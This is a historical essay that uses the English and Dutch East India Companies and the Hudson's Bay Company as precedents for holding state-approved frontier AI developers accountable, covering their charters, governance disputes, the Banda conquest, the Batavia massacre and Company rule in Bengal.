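# Chartered trading companies as a precedent for state-licensed AI developers

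## What a chartered company was, and what is being compared

A chartered company was a business that a crown, parliament or other ruling assembly created by a written grant called a charter. The charter usually gave the company the exclusive right to a trade in a named part of the world. European governments issued dozens of them between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries. Most of the precedent comes from three companies: the English (later British) East India Company of 1600, or EIC; the Dutch East India Company of 1602, or VOC after its Dutch initials; and the Hudson's Bay Company of 1670, or HBC. Each began as a group of investors fitting out ships, and each came to hold powers that most people now associate with governments, such as building forts, keeping soldiers and running courts. The people in Asia and North America who lived under those powers (here called "the governed") had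 no part in granting or renewing the charters.

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, resemble chartered companies in that they are private firms whose decisions affect people in many countries. They have come to treat the US government's approval as necessary before releasing a model, but that government answers only to American voters. Unlike a charter to rule, this approval gives a developer no territory, court, army or monopoly. The comparison therefore has to focus on how a private company with public effects answers for what it does, and to whom.

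### What a charter granted

A charter gave a group of merchants legal personality, which made the group a person in law, separate from its members. Elizabeth I's grant to the London merchants, excerpted in *Charter of the East India Company*, made them "one body corporate and politick". Such a body can own property, sign contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name, and it continues to exist when members die or sell their shares. The Hudson's Bay Company's *Charter and Supplemental Charter* (reissued by Project Gutenberg, 2004) lists the same capacities at length, including the use of a common seal. Continuity was useful in a trade with long voyages and permanent forts, since an ordinary partnership would have needed remaking whenever a partner died.

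The companies raised money as joint stock, meaning that many investors paid into one fund, managers traded with the whole of it, and each investor took a share of the profit in proportion to what he had put in. The VOC's charter let any resident of the United Provinces invest as much or as little as he chose, pay in three instalments, and withdraw his capital after ten years (Reynders and Gerritsen, 2009, *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company*). The HBC gave one vote for every £100 of stock and let smaller holders combine their holdings to make up a vote.

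Monopoly, the exclusive right to a trade, protected that money from competitors at home. The States General, the assembly that governed the Dutch Republic, forbade anyone outside the VOC to sail from the Netherlands past the Cape of Good Hope or through the Straits of Magellan for 21 years, on pain of losing ship and cargo. Charles II barred all other English subjects from the HBC's territory and split trespassers' goods evenly between the Crown and the company. But these grants bound only the grantor's own subjects. The Dutch could not keep Portuguese or English ships out of Asia by decree, which is probably one reason the companies wanted weapons as well as charters.

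Chartered companies used armed force under what historians call delegated sovereignty, in which a ruler lets someone else use the ruler's powers but keeps the ultimate title to them. East of the Cape of Good Hope, the VOC's agents could make contracts with princes in the name of the States General, build forts, keep soldiers, and appoint governors and judges. Those officers swore loyalty to both the States General and the company, and the company had to submit their appointments for approval once its ships came home.

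Charles II went further and made the HBC "true and absolute Lords and Proprietors" of the lands around Hudson Bay, which he named Rupert's Land. The company could make laws there, levy fines, try civil and criminal cases, and make war or peace with any people who were not Christians. The king kept allegiance and sovereign dominion, and required the company's laws to be reasonable and as close as possible to England's. He excluded land that his subjects or those of another Christian ruler already possessed, but not land that Indigenous peoples possessed. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *The Royal Charter for Incorporating the Hudson's Bay Company* describes the grant as a disregard of Indigenous sovereignty.

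The EIC started with much less power. Its first charter did not explicitly grant powers of war or diplomacy, and the Crown added them in stages. Inkstick's *The Company and the State Part I*, which draws on research by Swati Srivastava, says the company gained the right to raise ships and soldiers and to make or break peace in 1661. The company gained control of Bombay later that decade, and by 1677 it could mint its own money.

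### Why rulers used merchants

Cost is the plainest reason. The charter records that the Hudson's Bay Company's founders had already sent an expedition "at their own great Cost and Charges", and the king expected it to bring great advantage to his kingdom. In return he asked only for two elks and two black beavers, payable whenever he or his heirs visited the company's territory.

The Dutch had a more deliberate plan. Several companies from rival towns were already sailing to Asia, and the States General invited their directors to talks about a union. *The Rise of the Company-State* says that officials compelled the merger, whereas private merchants in London formed the EIC on their own account. The Republic was also at war, and its charter for the VOC provided for fights with Spanish and Portuguese ships and for the division of whatever the company captured, with a share for the state. Investors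 thus paid for a fleet that fought the Republic's enemies. *The Organization of the VOC* (Gaastra 1992) reports that the company soon forced the Portuguese back in Asia, while the EIC at first lacked financial capacity.

Two terms of the bargain are relevant to later attempts to control the VOC. The state could not use the company's ships, cannon or ammunition without its consent. The company also paid 25,000 pounds of 40 groats each (25,000 guilders) for its licence, which the States General immediately reinvested in the venture at their own profit and risk. The States General were therefore investors in the company they licensed, and stood to lose money if they disciplined it in ways that hurt its returns.

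A ruler who cannot afford to project power across an ocean contracts the work out, as the title of Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman's comparative history, *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), suggests. *Digital Bandung*, an Ideas Letter essay on the trend of describing technology firms as empires, similarly describes imperial rule in general as working through delegation and local intermediaries in search of "minimal outlays for maximal returns".

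### The three companies side by side

| | EIC | VOC | HBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grantor | Elizabeth I of England | States General of the United Netherlands | Charles II of England |
| Date | 31 December 1600 | 20 March 1602 | 2 May 1670 |
| Region | From the Cape of Good Hope to the Straits of Magellan | East of the Cape, and through the Straits of Magellan | Lands and waters inside Hudson Strait (Rupert's Land) |
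| Exclusive privilege | All English trade with the region | All Dutch voyages to the region | All English trade with the region, and ownership of the land |
| Governing powers | None explicit over war or diplomacy in 1600; soldiers, war and peace from 1661; later Bombay and a mint | Treaties in the States General's name, forts, governors, soldiers, judges | Laws, fines, courts, forts, war and peace with non-Christian peoples |
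| Term | Fifteen years, then permanent from 1609; Parliament later set fixed terms for its privileges | 21 years, with later renewals | No limit |
| End | Loss of Indian government to the Crown in 1858; dissolution in 1874 | Dissolution in 1799 | Surrender of governing rights in 1869; the business survived until its bankruptcy in 2025 |

The differences in term matter because an expiry date gives the grantor a chance to refuse renewal or bargain over it. Elizabeth's grant was a fifteen-year experiment before the Crown made the company permanent, according to the encyclopedia entry *English East India Company (EIC)*. The VOC's first charter ran for 21 years, but the company lasted almost two centuries, by the dates in the World History Encyclopedia. Charles II gave the HBC its powers forever, and the company gave them up only when Canada wanted the land and paid £300,000 for the transfer,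 as Moore (2026) recounts in *The HBC Charter Comes Home*.

### Company-states, and whose authority they held

By 1833 even one of the EIC's own employees, the historian and politician Thomas Babington Macaulay, found its position very strange. A society of traders had charge of more people, revenue and soldiers than the British executive managed directly. Adam Smith had earlier called the arrangement a "strange absurdity". *The Company-State* (Stern, 2011) quotes both men but disputes the account behind their surprise, that a commercial firm became a government only after its conquests in Bengal from 1757.

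Stern uses the term "company-state" for a chartered company that also made war and treaties, collected taxes, and ran courts. He argues that the EIC was one long before it ruled Bengal. Peers (2012) cites some of the evidence in a review of Stern's book. In the late 1680s the company was at war with both Siam and the nawab (the Mughal governor) of Bengal, and had recently put down a rebellion at Bombay. In Madras, its officials decided who could carry an umbrella, and in 1687 the company gave the city a mayor and twelve aldermen.

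There is a strong case that the VOC borrowed this authority from the States General. *The Rise of the Company-State* traces the company's mixed nature to a single article of its charter, number 35, and the duty to contract in the States General's name fits that reading. It is harder to say whether the EIC borrowed all of its authority or held some of its own. It governed its settlements somewhat as a manorial lord or a chartered town might, and it collected grants from Asian rulers as well as English ones. Between 1715 and 1717 John Surman led an embassy to the Mughal emperor Farrukhsiyar. His many requests included the right to coin money at Bombay and to punish Mughal subjects for crimes within the company's bounds in Bengal. After spending heavily on presents, the company got its *farman*, or imperial grant.

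Phillips and Sharman build on Stern, but they start with the rulers who granted powers, while he starts with the company that exercised them. The difference matters in practice because a state can take back powers it has lent, but a company may also hold powers it got elsewhere. In 1765 the EIC obtained the diwani, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, from the Mughal emperor. British ministers had not lent that power and could not simply recall it, so they had to put pressure on the company.

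Stern ends his account in the early nineteenth century, when, according to Raianu (2025), a centralising national state displaced this layered and plural sovereignty. A company with its own army and criminal courts would be an anomaly today.

### Accountability and its parts

Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. This body, called the forum, may be a court, a parliament, a regulator or a shareholders' meeting. A claim that a company was accountable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who had to answer, to which forum, for what conduct, and under threat of what sanction.

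The HBC's charter gave its shareholders all four. The governor and a committee of seven answered for the voyages, sales and other company business to the general court, the meeting of shareholders that elected them every November. A majority could remove them if they behaved badly in office. The VOC's investors had weaker means of removing anyone, but they had detailed rights to information. Directors swore to keep honest accounts and not to favour large shareholders over small ones. Every ten years the company had to hold a public audit of its general accounts and advertise it on posters. A province or city whose inhabitants had invested 50,000 guilders could demand a statement of each returning cargo. Fleet commanders had to give the States General a written report on every voyage.

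The answers to the same four questions are very different for a Cree hunter who traded at an HBC fort. The company's own governor and council could judge anyone who lived under them. If someone appealed against a sentence, the company could seize him and ship him to England as a prisoner, to appear before the company again. Votes came with stock, so the hunter had none. The company could compensate itself from the goods or estates of local people who injured its trade, but no clause gives those people a matching claim against the company. It could keep its fines "without any Account therefore to Us", meaning the king. The charter formally provided a remedy by allowing the company to be sued in any court, but the English courts were across the Atlantic.

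The VOC's charter is similarly one-sided. It provides for compensation when someone in Asia cheats or mistreats the company's people, and it lets the company's governors and officers bring grievances to the States General, but it has no procedure for grievances from the people those governors ruled. A company could therefore meet every duty to its investors, and many of its duties to the state, without having to explain itself to the people it governed.

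In practice, a company could be milder than these formal powers suggest. For about 150 years, Moore argues, the Cree and their neighbours dealt with the HBC as independent peoples whose goodwill it needed, and it fought no wars against them. They had bargaining power because they could take their furs to other buyers. That is a real check on a company, but it lasts only while there are other buyers.

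### How to test a precedent

A likeness between an old company and a new one proves little by itself. An essay in The Ideas Letter warns that explaining something new by something old does not always clarify it, especially when the picture of the past is oversimplified. One of its examples comes from Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who write about "data colonialism" and compare the terms and conditions that people accept with a click to the *Requerimiento*. Spanish conquerors read this edict out to Indigenous communities who understood none of it, and it told them to submit or face dispossession and enslavement. The scenes are similar, but the essay objects that people under colonial rule could hardly overlook their subordination, whereas the harvesting of personal data is largely invisible to those it affects.

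A sounder test is to find what caused the old failure, then ask whether that cause is present now. After 1821, for example, the HBC imposed its prices and conditions on Indigenous fur traders, ruthlessly in Moore's judgement. It could do so because it had absorbed its one important rival, the North West Company, that year. Its royal monopoly doesn't explain the change, because the monopoly dated from 1670, and until the merger those traders had weighed the HBC's offers against those of its competitors in Montreal. Blaming the charter would lead us to dismiss the precedent, since no AI developer has a legal monopoly. The merger instead suggests asking how many alternatives remain for the people who depend on a given developer, which could change from year to year.

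Causes are rarely easy to isolate, and three companies are a small sample, but their charters differ in useful ways. The Dutch state held a stake in its company, while the HBC never faced a renewal date. If the same failure occurred in both companies, neither the stake nor the lack of a renewal date is likely to fully explain it. Remedies need the same scrutiny. A control that restrained the EIC may have depended on something particular to its time, such as the company's need for Parliament's money or renewed consent. Copying the control without checking for such conditions would be a mistake.

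## The Dutch East India Company, 1602 to 1799

Most of the VOC's 21-year charter deals with ships, spices and the pay of directors. A single clause gave the company the powers that made it a company-state, with its own treaties, forts, soldiers and judges. In Reynders and Gerritsen's translation, the purpose of these powers was "to promote trade". The States General and the company could dismiss a governor or judge for corruption or dishonesty, but the charter set no limit on how much force these officials could use in Asia, or against whom.

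### Six chambers and seventeen directors

The company had six branches, called chambers, in Amsterdam, Zeeland, Delft, Rotterdam, Hoorn and Enkhuizen. Each grew out of an earlier trading company and kept its own directors. Amsterdam supplied half the money for each fleet, Zeeland a quarter, and the other four the rest. A central board, the Seventeen Directors, decided how many ships would sail, when, and where. Amsterdam chose eight of the seventeen, so it needed only one more vote for a majority. If the board could not agree on an important matter, the States General decided it.

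The charter named more than seventy founding directors, who held office for life. Once deaths had reduced their number to sixty, the surviving directors of a chamber proposed three candidates for each vacancy, and the provincial government chose one. *Shareholder Activism at the Dutch East India Company 1622* (de Jongh, 2010) reports that Holland, the richest province, delegated its choice to the mayors of the five towns with chambers. Shareholders had no vote, and the company never held a shareholders' meeting.

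Shareholders in the Dutch East India Company (VOC) had no vote, which was unusual even then. *An Admiralty for Asia* (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker, 2010) compares the VOC to the boards that ran the Dutch navy, and counts 22 articles of the charter that concern the directors against six that concern the shareholders. It gives two reasons for this imbalance. Directors of the earlier companies helped to draft the charter and protected their own positions. The States General also wanted the company to fight Spain and Portugal, and shareholders with votes might have refused to pay for that.

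Earlier Dutch companies had lasted for a single voyage. When the ships came home, the directors settled the accounts, paid out the investors, and had to ask for money again, so they had reason not to treat investors too badly. The VOC's investors had to wait ten years before they could withdraw their money from the company. The public audit due in 1612, and the right to withdraw after it, were nearly the only leverage they had over the directors.

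### Investors without accounts

Isaac Le Maire invested 85,000 guilders in the company in 1602. According to Ekama's *Courting conflict* (2018), this was the largest single stake in any chamber. He was a founding director but left the board in 1605. De Jongh thinks the company probably forced him out on suspicion of fraud, while Gelderblom and colleagues suggest he left because he had lost hope of making money from a company so busy with war.

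In January 1609 Le Maire sent a long complaint to Johan van Oldenbarnevelt, the Republic's most senior official. He wrote that the company sent out too few ships, was sinking into debt and had paid no dividend, and that its directors took no advice, enriched themselves and were trying to avoid publishing the accounts due in 1612. Le Maire was not a neutral witness, since he had held secret talks with the king of France about a rival company and above all wanted the VOC's monopoly narrowed. After Oldenbarnevelt turned him down, Le Maire and his partners sold large numbers of shares they did not own, hoping that a falling price would persuade investors to demand their money back. The price fell from 212 per cent of face value in 1607 to 126 per cent in 1609. The authorities then banned such sales.

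He was right about the accounts, though. The directors asked the States General to excuse them from the audit because they feared a rush of withdrawals. According to Gelderblom and colleagues, the States General first demanded full accounts for the first decade and yearly ones after that, but gave way in November 1613. The exemption plainly broke the charter. It also made the company's capital permanent, since investors could now get out only by selling their shares to someone else. De Jongh allows that permanent capital may have strengthened the VOC against the EIC, which still raised money for limited periods. But the directors also learned that the state would support them even when they broke their own charter.

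Ten years later the company again produced no accounts, and the directors asked for a fifty-year renewal. In 1622 a group of shareholders who held almost 40 per cent of the capital responded with a series of anonymous pamphlets. They alleged that directors bought silk from the company at a third below the price that waiting merchants would have paid, and resold it to those merchants within hours. Directors also earned a one per cent commission on the cost of fitting out ships, so they earned more when a ship cost more. A director who sold the company overpriced beef or rope profited from both the sale and the commission. The directors answered that the charter did not forbid them to trade with the company, and that an audit was difficult because ships were at thirty different places in Asia.

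The government of Holland sided with the directors. It banned one of the pamphlets, offered 400 guilders for the name of its author or printer, and stopped the complainants from suing over their rights under the old charter. Their only real leverage was over a new West India Company. The Republic was trying to raise money for it, and the complainants did their best to discourage investors.

The large shareholders got some of what they wanted when the States General renewed the VOC's charter for another 21 years in December 1622 and amended it again the following March. De Jongh's account makes it possible to compare what they won with what they actually received.

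| Concession in the renewed charter | What happened |
|---|---|
| A public audit, with auditors chosen by large shareholders | Amsterdam's directors refused access to the books, removed them in 1624, and declared the matter closed |
| Nine supervisors chosen by large shareholders, with a right to advise the Seventeen and read letters from Asia | Amsterdam's directors kept the list of eligible shareholders secret and invited their own allies to choose |
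| Official approval before a director could sell goods to the company | Many directors were themselves the city magistrates who gave the approval |
| Limited terms, and a say for large shareholders in nominations | The company often ignored the rules when it filled vacancies |

The shareholders also asked for the nine supervisors to have votes on the central board. Six of the Republic's seven provinces agreed, but Holland, home to five of the six chambers, blocked the proposal. In 1625 the States General needed two favours from the VOC and stopped pressing for the accounts. It wanted the company to pay for two French ships the company had captured, and to honour bills that Dutch diplomats in England had drawn on the company.

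One pamphleteer had wanted to go much further and take war, justice and policing away from the merchants. A council of lawyers and soldiers would handle them, and the state would maintain the forts. A draft charter for the West India Company had proposed something similar in 1606, with one body for trade and another for government. People at the time could therefore see the trouble with combining the two, but they objected mainly that war wasted investors' money and that merchants were bad at it. None of the shareholders' demands that de Jongh describes would have given the company's subjects a way to complain.

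He argues that the protest eventually died down because the VOC began to make a great deal of money. Some of that money came from a monopoly on nutmeg and mace, which the company had secured by conquering the Banda Islands.

### The Banda Islands, 1609 to 1621

The Bandas are a small group of islands in what is now eastern Indonesia, and in the seventeenth century nutmeg and mace grew nowhere else. The islands had no king, and leading men called *orang kaya*, several hundred on the largest island alone, spoke for the coastal villages.

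The VOC usually began with a treaty that offered local rulers protection from Portugal and Spain in return for their spices at a fixed price. Once it had a treaty, it could use force to defend its rights to the crop, according to World History Commons. The Banda islanders had little reason to keep such a bargain, and some who had signed an early agreement went on selling to others. In 1609 a Dutch admiral, Pieter Verhoeff, arrived to enforce the agreement. According to Macmillan's *Merchant Kings*, a popular history, he wanted to apply it to all the islands, including those whose leaders had signed nothing. When he began building a fort on the island of Neira, the Bandanese ambushed and killed him.

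The company tried another treaty in 1616. The treaty, reproduced in *Treaties, Trade and Violence*, required the Bandanese to hand over all their nutmeg and to stop trading with the English, the French, and merchants from Makassar, an Asian power with close ties to the islands. The Dutch then treated sales to anyone else as a breach of contract. *History Banda Islands*, by the Dutch maritime museum Het Scheepvaartmuseum, puts the word "violation" in quotation marks because the company had forced the contract on the islanders.

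Jan Pieterszoon Coen, who became governor-general (the company's chief officer in Asia) in these years, had been Verhoeff's secretary in 1609. He concluded that the company would control the nutmeg only if it drove out or killed the people who grew it. About 14,000 people lived on the islands at the time, according to an article on Histori Bersama, a site that publishes translated writing on Dutch colonial history. The article also reports that the company's board approved Coen's plan for a large expedition. The conquest was therefore company policy rather than the excess of an officer too far away to restrain.

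Coen led the expedition in 1621 and took Great Banda, the main island. His men arrested 44 *orang kaya* on suspicion of plotting to murder him, questioned them on the rack, and executed them. The figure of 44 comes from Atlas of Mutual Heritage's *Banda Lontor*, while Histori Bersama's *Banda* gives 47. Many islanders fled into the mountains, where hunger and hardship killed more people than the soldiers did. The company shipped around 800 others to Batavia, its capital on Java. It then divided the nutmeg gardens into plots for Dutch settlers, who worked them with enslaved labour.

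Nobody knows how many people died. An estimate on Histori Bersama puts the dead at 2,500 or more and the number left on the islands at only 480 of the 14,000 inhabitants. The rest include the dead, people whom the company deported or enslaved, and an unknown number who escaped by boat. Scholars including Marjolein van Pagee, who wrote a book on the conquest, call it a genocide. The legal meaning of genocide depends on an intention to destroy a group, so Coen's conclusion beforehand that the Bandanese had to go is stronger evidence than the uncertain death count.

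People in the Republic could have learned what happened on Banda in 1621 from a printed Dutch account, *Vvaerachtich verhael, van 'tgeene inde eylanden van Banda, in Oost-Indien*. According to its library record, Coen had the population murdered so that nutmeg and mace could grow in peace. Histories of the conquest usually report that the directors told Coen they would have preferred milder means, but still rewarded him. The directors later sent him back to Asia for a second term as governor-general. An article in the Dutch review *De Gids* cites the minutes of the States General for 24 November 1623, when Coen handed in a written report on how the company had acquired its lands. The States General thanked him for the report, which mentioned the subjugation of Banda.

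### The Batavia massacre of 1740

When Adriaan Valckenier was governor-general, thousands of Chinese migrants lived in and around Batavia, many of them working in the sugar mills outside the walls. After the sugar trade slumped, his government decided to deport Chinese people it considered suspicious or idle to the company's possessions in Ceylon. A rumour spread that the deportees were being thrown overboard. In early October 1740 armed Chinese bands attacked company posts outside the city, and from 9 October soldiers, sailors and townspeople turned on the Chinese inside it. They killed people in their homes, as well as prisoners and hospital patients. Most accounts put the dead at about 10,000.

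Valckenier had a rival on his council, Gustaaf Willem van Imhoff. Each blamed the other for the disaster, and in December Valckenier had van Imhoff and two of his allies arrested and shipped to the Netherlands. The directors, already dissatisfied with Valckenier, sided with van Imhoff and made him the next governor-general. Company officers detained Valckenier at the Cape of Good Hope on his way home and took him back to Batavia, where he faced several charges, including one for his part in the massacre. A prosecutor demanded the death penalty in 1744, but Valckenier died in prison in 1751 before the case ended.

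Valckenier therefore lost his office and his freedom after a massacre, whereas Coen had lost neither. But a company court heard the case, in a city that his enemy van Imhoff had come back to govern, and van Imhoff had himself sat on the council during the killing. Probably no one would have prosecuted Valckenier if he had not arrested van Imhoff, who had better friends among the directors. He seems to have answered mainly to his rivals, who made the killing one part of their case against him. Coen had no such rival, or at least none who could use Banda to bring him down.

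### Why the States General rarely intervened

The States General could be very demanding about affairs in Asia when it wanted something, so distance alone does not explain its restraint. Gelderblom and colleagues report that the commander of the company's first fleet carried secret instructions to attack the Spanish and Portuguese, which he was to open only after passing the Cape. In 1604 and 1605 the States General warned the directors to fight harder. The company replied with a bill for its forts and soldiers, and from 1609 it received a yearly subsidy, which rose from 20,000 guilders to 300,000 by 1615. The company's fleet also served as a naval reserve for the Republic. A state at war had little reason to weaken an ally that paid for much of its own fighting, even when investors or Asian rulers had good grounds for complaint.

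Charter renewals should have given the States General its greatest control over the company. In 1622 it used the renewal to win concessions for investors, but then let the directors ignore them. In 1647 the company paid it 1.5 million guilders for an extension to 1672, according to About the North's *Verenigde Oostindische Compagnie*. Payments like this gave the state an interest in the company's survival and probably made refusing to renew harder to imagine each time.

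The directors also belonged to the class that governed the Republic. Two or even three of Amsterdam's four mayors were usually also VOC directors, and some directors sat in the provincial assemblies or the States General. Leading families handed out seats on the board as valuable favours. The shareholders who complained about the directors knew they had to ask many of the same men for help, and people in Asia could not even ask.

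A foreign government could get a hearing for its complaints against the company, but the Bandanese, who had lost many of their leaders in 1621, had no ambassador in The Hague. In 1623 company officers on Ambon, another spice island, tortured and executed a group of English merchants whom they accused of plotting to seize the fort. The English ambassador, Dudley Carleton, complained to the States General that the Dutch had invented the plot to get rid of competitors. De Gids records that the States General treated his complaint as a dispute between two private parties and resolved to keep the state out of it. The States General did, however, question the directors, who indignantly denied the charge.

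### Debt, nationalisation and what came after

In the eighteenth century the company's trade weakened and its finances slowly worsened. During the Fourth Anglo-Dutch War of 1780 to 1784, British ships captured its cargoes and cut off its sales. The company still had to pay for its forts and garrisons, and it needed public loans and guarantees to survive. By the mid-1790s it owed more than 100 million guilders.

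The company lost its political protection in 1795, when a revolution with French support overthrew the old governing families. The new Batavian Republic replaced the Seventeen Directors with a committee of its own, nationalised the company in 1796 and let the charter lapse at the end of 1799. *Dutch East India Company* (2019) notes that the government took over all the assets and that the company's territories became government colonies. The state also took on the company's debts. The British state brought the EIC under control in stages while that company was still in business, but the Dutch state acquired an empire largely because the company that owned it had gone bankrupt, without any court or assembly having judged it unfit to rule.

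Little changed at first for most people in Java and the Moluccas (the spice islands that include Banda and Ambon) after the company ended. Peasants in the highlands of western Java still had to grow coffee and deliver it at a price set by their rulers. From 1830 the colonial government spread compulsory crops across much of the island, which made the obligation heavier. British forces occupied the Moluccas during the wars with France, but the Dutch restored the spice monopolies when they returned. Slavery remained legal in the colony until 1860. The clearest change was that governors-general now answered to ministers in The Hague instead of to a board of merchants. From 1848 a parliament had some power to question those ministers about the colonies, though only better-off Dutch men could vote for it.

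## The English East India Company from trade to rule in Bengal, 1600 to 1772

English monarchs kept adding to the EIC's powers for more than eighty years after its first charter, often to deal with a problem the company already had. Its most valuable grant, the revenue of Bengal, came from a Mughal emperor after the company had defeated him and his allies in battle.

### What the first charter allowed

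Accounts of the 1600 charter differ on whether it allowed the company to wage war. Ilbert's *The Government of India* (1922) lists a trading monopoly and the power to make laws for the company's agents and sailors and to punish them with fines or prison. The abstract of the charter on British History Online adds terms on customs duties and silver exports, but nothing about making war. However, according to Srivastava's *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022), the company could wage war with the Crown's ships from 1600.

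The nearest clause in the abstract let the company send out six ships and six pinnaces (small vessels) a year with 500 mariners, unless the royal navy was putting to sea. This seems to be a promise that the queen would not hold back the company's ships and sailors unless she needed them. It does not let the company use her ships, so the texts support Ilbert's reading.

The company could still do more than trade. Before each early voyage it obtained a separate royal commission that let the commander use martial law on his crew, a power the charter alone did not give him. The charter also barred the company from places that belonged to friendly Christian rulers who did not want its trade, but it did not protect non-Christian rulers in Asia in the same way.

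### Powers added by later charters

Ilbert's summaries make it possible to follow the additions in order.

| Grant | What it added |
|---|---|
| 1609, James I | No end date, but the Crown could withdraw the charter at three years' notice if the trade harmed the nation |
| 1615 and 1623, James I | Power to issue its own commissions for martial law at sea, and then for punishing its servants on land, with a jury in capital cases |
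| 1661, Charles II | Command of its forts, warships, peace or war with non-Christians, and courts |
| 1669, Charles II | Bombay, for £10 a year, with power to make laws there and use martial law against mutiny and rebellion |
| 1677, Charles II | Coinage at Bombay |
| 1683, Charles II | An army, martial law in its settlements, and a court for shipping and trade |
| 1686, James II | Naval officers, martial law on its ships in wartime, and coinage in all its forts |

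The Crown kept some control on paper. In 1683 Charles II reserved the right to make peace or war himself whenever he chose. The EIC's laws and punishments also had to be reasonable and consistent with English law, much like those of the HBC.

The company affected the people it governed most directly through its courts. Under the 1661 charter, the governor and council of each settlement, who also ran the trade, could judge everyone who lived under them. *Selected Documents on Eighteenth Century Anglo-Indian Legal History* takes this to cover all residents, whatever their origin. The council at Madras made little use of this power until 1678, when it began to hear cases in the fort's chapel on Wednesdays and Saturdays.

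The 1683 charter required a judge trained in civil law, which might have separated the two jobs. John St John went to Surat, on India's west coast, with commissions from both the king and the company. He soon quarrelled with the company's governor, Sir John Child, who restricted him to maritime cases and appointed someone else to hear the rest. When the company planned a town government for Madras in 1687, its head in London argued against giving anyone in India a commission directly from the king. He thought "the wind of extraordinary honour in their heads" would make such people too haughty to manage. James II let the company issue the Madras charter under its own seal.

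In 1693 the company missed a quarterly payment of a new tax and forfeited its charter. The replacement, which Linguistic DNA reproduces, restored everything from islands and castles to gunpowder. The Crown could cancel it if the company refused any new rules made before 29 September 1694. The company had already rejected most of an earlier set. It objected especially to a proposal to wind up its joint stock after 21 years, because it had spent at least £250,000 on a fort at Bencoolen in Sumatra and expected to spend £200,000 more. Forts made a time limit harder to enforce, because the company could argue that the nation would lose them. Ilbert writes that Sir Josiah Child, who dominated the company in London, used lavish bribes to help obtain the new charter.

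The king chartered a rival company in 1698, after its backers agreed to lend the government £2 million at 8 per cent. The rival had similar powers to raise soldiers and set up courts. The old company bought a large stake in it, and the two had fully merged by 1709. The merged company made more loans in return for extensions of its monopoly, as the VOC had paid for its renewals. The government used renewals mainly to raise money and seldom to examine how the company treated people in Asia.

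### Plassey and Buxar

By the late 1720s Bengal supplied 70 per cent of the company's trade, according to Srivastava. The *farman* that Surman's embassy obtained in 1717 had exempted the company's goods in Bengal from customs in return for a small yearly payment. Many of the company's employees also used its passes to carry their own goods duty-free, which cost the nawab revenue.

Siraj ud-Daulah, who became nawab in 1756, objected to this abuse and to new fortifications at Calcutta, the company's main settlement in Bengal. He captured the town that June. Robert Clive, a company officer from Madras, retook it in January 1757 and then plotted with one of the nawab's commanders, Mir Jafar, and with local bankers who wanted a different ruler. At Plassey on 23 June 1757 Clive had about 3,000 soldiers against perhaps 50,000, but Mir Jafar and his fellow plotters kept most of the nawab's army out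 of the fighting. Mir Jafar's side then killed Siraj ud-Daulah, and the company installed Mir Jafar as nawab.

The new nawab, Mir Jafar, owed the company a large sum in compensation and also gave its officers presents, including £234,000 to Clive. When he fell behind with his payments, the company's council in Calcutta replaced him in 1760 with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim. Mir Qasim handed over the districts of Burdwan, Midnapur and Chittagong and gave the councillors presents.

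Private trade caused the next war. Company servants were now dealing in salt, tobacco and other goods inside Bengal and refusing to pay the duties that Indian merchants paid. In 1763 Mir Qasim abolished the duties for everyone, which put Indian merchants on equal terms. Most of the council insisted that he reimpose the duties on Indians. Fighting followed, and the council brought back Mir Jafar. Mir Qasim escaped to neighbouring Awadh and allied with its ruler, Shuja ud-Daula, and the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II. The company's army defeated them at Buxar on 22 October 1764.

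Plassey had depended on a plot inside the nawab's army, but Buxar was a hard-fought victory over the strongest rulers in the region. It put the emperor under the company's control. He had little land or money left, but other rulers still recognised his right to grant offices.

### The diwani and dual government

Clive returned as governor in 1765, and on 12 August Shah Alam granted the company the diwani of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The company promised him 2.6 million rupees a year in return.

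The Mughals normally divided power in a province between a diwan, who collected the revenue and heard disputes over property, and a nazim, who commanded the troops, kept order and oversaw criminal justice. Bengal's nawabs had come to hold both offices. The 1765 grant made the company diwan, while the nawab remained nazim in name. He had no revenue of his own and depended on a company allowance, which began at about 5.4 million rupees a year and soon shrank. The company also controlled the only important army.

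Historians call this arrangement dual government. Ilbert's term "double government" refers to a different arrangement, in which the company and the British state shared power over India until 1858.

The company had few people who knew the languages or the tax records, so it left the work to an Indian official, Muhammad Reza Khan. He was already the nawab's deputy, and the company, as diwan, made him its deputy too. A senior company servant, the Resident at the nawab's court in Murshidabad, supervised him. A farmer with a complaint about his taxes therefore dealt with officials who followed the company's orders but were not its employees. If one of the company's agents beat him, he had to seek justice from a nawab whose income the company set.

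The nawab was useful to the company in diplomacy too. Clive told the directors that other Europeans might take "umbrage" and hold back revenue if the company openly claimed to be the nawab of Bengal. But in 1769 he told Parliament that the company's members were "sovereigns of a rich, populous, fruitful country" with twenty million subjects and an army of fifty thousand. The company could hardly take credit for governing Bengal while leaving the responsibility to the nawab.

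### Whose authority the directors thought they held

Srivastava tests whether the company's leaders in London shared Clive's view, using the records of 16,740 meetings between 1678 and 1795. These were meetings of the directors, held three times a week, and of the shareholders, held quarterly. Because people at the time did not consistently use "sovereign" and "sovereignty", she looks mainly for claims about the company's "rights". She also counts how often the company's sovereignty came up as an item of business at directors' meetings between 1750 and 1775.

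Her main finding is that the directors stopped describing their authority as a privilege lent by the Crown and Parliament and began to claim it as the company's own. Discussion increased around peace agreements with the French in 1753 and 1765, increased again after the diwani, and peaked in 1773, when Parliament was preparing to regulate the company. She argues that peace talks pushed the company towards this view because its negotiators had to state what it held and by what right.

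In their petitions, the directors defended the company's "rights, privileges, and inheritances" against the rival company in 1698, but by 1772 they spoke only of rights. They also acted on this claim to rights in 1769, when they refused the Crown's request to give the commander of a royal ship a vote on the company's councils in India. They let him join discussions of peace and war only when the king's forces were involved, although the 1683 charter allowed the king to take over such decisions whenever he liked.

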